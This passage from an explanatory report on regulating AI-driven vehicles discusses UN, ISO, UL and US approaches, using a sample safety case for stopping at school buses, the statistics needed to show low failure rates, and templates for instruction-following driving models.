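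The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through the manufacturer's procedures instead. A manufacturer would run an "AI management system" covering its training data, model development, testing and changes. The proposal aims to avoid special tests for AI and a new approval for each model update, which would let manufacturers release safety fixes quickly. But a manufacturer could follow every procedure and still release a network that had become worse at recognising a stop arm. The audit would therefore have to check what the manufacturer tests after retraining as well as whether it has a testing procedure.

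Software updates already come under UN Regulation No. 156, which requires manufacturers to assess whether an update affects anything an authority has approved. This is hard to assess for a retrained network, because any of its behaviour might have changed. The working group has left the thresholds for updates to a second phase, along with end-to-end AI and remote assistance. The group for this phase first meets on 7 December 2026, and its proposals are due by January 2029.

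ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, goes further on training data. Under it, engineers have to specify, check and maintain a dataset much as they would a component. For school buses, a company would have to decide in advance that its data need buses at dusk, buses with broken lights and buses on empty roads, and then check whether they contain enough of each. An auditor could check that list without interpreting the model's weights.

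### A safety case for a stopped school bus

Suppose a company has to support the claim "the car remains stopped for a loading school bus". A short safety case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm | Recordings and track tests in varied light, weather and traffic | The network relies on a cue that the next bus lacks |
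| Once it has recognised the bus, it stops and stays stopped | Review of the written rule, simulation | An end-to-end network has no written rule to review |
| Nothing else overrides the stop | A list of every function and person able to move the car, with tests of each | The engineers leave something off the list |
| If the car is unsure, it waits for a correct answer | Remote assistants' error rate on recorded buses | Assistants do worse on a busy morning than in the test |
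| Updates do not undo any of this | The same tests repeated for every release | The new fault is too rare for the tests to catch |

The third sub-claim covers the kind of fault Waymo found in 2025, when a courtesy feature overrode the stop, and the fourth covers the wrong answer from a remote assistant in Austin. An auditor can check both without interpreting the neural network, by asking for the list, looking for missing items and comparing the assistants' answers with the video.

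A single network creates an evidence gap in the first two rows. In a modular car, an auditor can read the rule in the second row, and only recognition must be judged from tests. In a car with a single network, the two rows merge into one claim, that the car stops for loading buses, and the only evidence for it comes from watching the car stop.

As with freeway closures, the company would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. But if each car in a fleet of 3,000 met one loading school bus per school day, the fleet would meet 15,000 a week, and at a failure rate of one in 1,000 it would illegally pass 15 of them. To show with 95% confidence that the whole fleet would average less than one failure in a 36-week school year, the company would need about 1.6 million tests without a failure.

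Experiments like the one that erased trucks from Alpamayo's camera images can narrow the gap. The company could erase the flashing lights, the stop arm and the other stopped cars in turn. If the car still stops every time, the first sub-claim is better supported, but only for the cues the engineers thought to erase.

Monitoring can catch some of what the tests miss. If this fleet failed at one bus in 1,000, it would make about three illegal passes a day. But a car that fails to recognise a bus won't log that it has passed one, so the company needs a separate check, such as a different model that reviews the recordings, or reports from school districts with cameras on their buses.

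UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, requires companies to connect such measurements to particular claims. The company might claim that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in every 100,000 loading buses. If the cars did worse, it would have to treat the claim as false and revise the safety case, even if no child had been hurt.

### A template for models that take instructions

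Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, offer reusable safety case templates for vision-language-action models, which take in images and words and produce driving actions. They were concerned that a passenger can tell such a car to do something dangerous, a hazard that older safety cases don't cover. For example, someone late for work might tell it to drive round the school bus.

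Their method starts with a standard hazard analysis. The analyst lists what the system is supposed to do, imagines each function failing in nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, and rates how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. Yu and colleagues add a list of safe instructions and their expected outcomes, because a car that rejected every instruction would never reach its destination. The analyst then uses one template to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other to argue that it accepts safe ones, dividing each claim by situation until each part is narrow enough to support with evidence.

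They applied the method to SimLingo, a research model that drives with a camera in the CARLA simulator. The safety case limits its main claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, to those conditions. It therefore provides no evidence about real streets, but it makes the scope of its claim clear.

The templates help find claims that a company has forgotten, but they don't make the evidence any stronger. One of the basic claims about SimLingo is that it processes the camera's information properly. This is a broader version of the first row of the school-bus table, and it leaves the same gap. Analysts following the procedure also search the system's documents for evidence that supports each of the smallest claims. They may revise a template when they notice a weakness, but the published procedure has no separate step for finding evidence against a claim. For an unreadable network, that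 step matters most, because successful drives are easy to collect.

### Self-certification in the United States

Because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, the law requires federal safety standards to be objective, so that a company can run a test and know whether it has passed. For example, a standard can require a car to stop within a set distance from a set speed. No federal standard sets a comparable test for how well an automated system drives, and the Alliance quotes NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for one "do not yet exist".

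NHTSA therefore relies on reports and investigations after crashes. Under the version of its Standing General Order that took effect in June 2025, a company must report a serious crash within five days of learning of it if automation was in use within 30 seconds of impact. Serious crashes include those involving a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. The agency can then investigate and, if it finds a defect, press for a recall. NHTSA has since asked the White House budget office to reinstate this reporting for another three years, with changes to reduce the burden on companies.

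These powers have produced detailed evidence about Tesla and Waymo, but a duty to report crashes does not cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anything. NHTSA also asked Tesla about training data and error rates only after crashes in poor visibility. Under the UN rules, much of that material for a driverless system would belong in the safety case that an authority reviews before approval.

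Federal policy may move part of the way towards the UN model. In July 2026 NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, safety management, remote assistance and roadworks. It is taking comments until July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. It does not appear to have become law, and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January.

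### Who sets the pass mark

Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the new rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Supporters think this is right for a technology that is still changing. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, welcomed the rules as technology-neutral and expects them to prevent a confusing mix of national approaches, according to the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

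A good argument for this flexibility is that a fixed list of tests covers only the hazards its writers thought of, and a company can train a network to pass the tests, as it could with RDW's fixed routes. With a safety case, the company has to identify the hazards of its own system on the roads where that system will drive.

But the manufacturer also helps to decide what counts as safe enough. Under draft UN guidance, each company should explain how it defines and applies the standard of a "competent and careful" driver. Its definition can change whether a car is judged to have driven safely enough. In the Santa Monica collision, Waymo's car may have done better than an attentive human travelling at the same speed, but worse than one who had already slowed down for the school. A company could defend either driver as its benchmark.

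The Alliance supported adopting the text, but objects that nobody has defined this driver in measurable terms and that companies must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without knowing how many are enough. It also thinks the rules interfere too much with how companies run their simulations and organise their staff. These complaints are compatible, since a regulator could set a limit on results and leave the methods open. However, the Alliance also opposes a review before sale in the United States, and without one companies would judge their own evidence.

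The Alliance doubts that any country yet has the expertise to assess a safety case in the depth the draft requires. If it is right, an authority may check only that the document is complete, not whether its argument is correct. A company can also leave out inconvenient facts, as Cruise did in its first crash reports. ETSC criticised earlier EU rules on related grounds, arguing that an audit alone could not verify that a car obeys another country's traffic laws and that the car should also be tested on that country's roads. Britain has since found that some requirements in the UN text have no instructions for assessing them.

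A regulator could set some pass marks without being able to read a network. For example, it could allow at most one illegal pass per 100,000 loading school buses. Showing before approval that the cars met this limit would take about 300,000 encounters without an illegal pass, which is too many for a test programme. The fleet of 3,000 cars in the earlier example would meet that many buses in 100 school days, so the limit would have to apply in service, and the authority would have to be ready to restrict the cars if they exceeded it. The authority would also need a count of buses that didn't depend on the cars' own network.

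China's representative told the UN working party that the country's rules build on the draft Global Technical Regulation with "additional and more detailed provisions". GlobalAutoRegs reports that the resulting mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.
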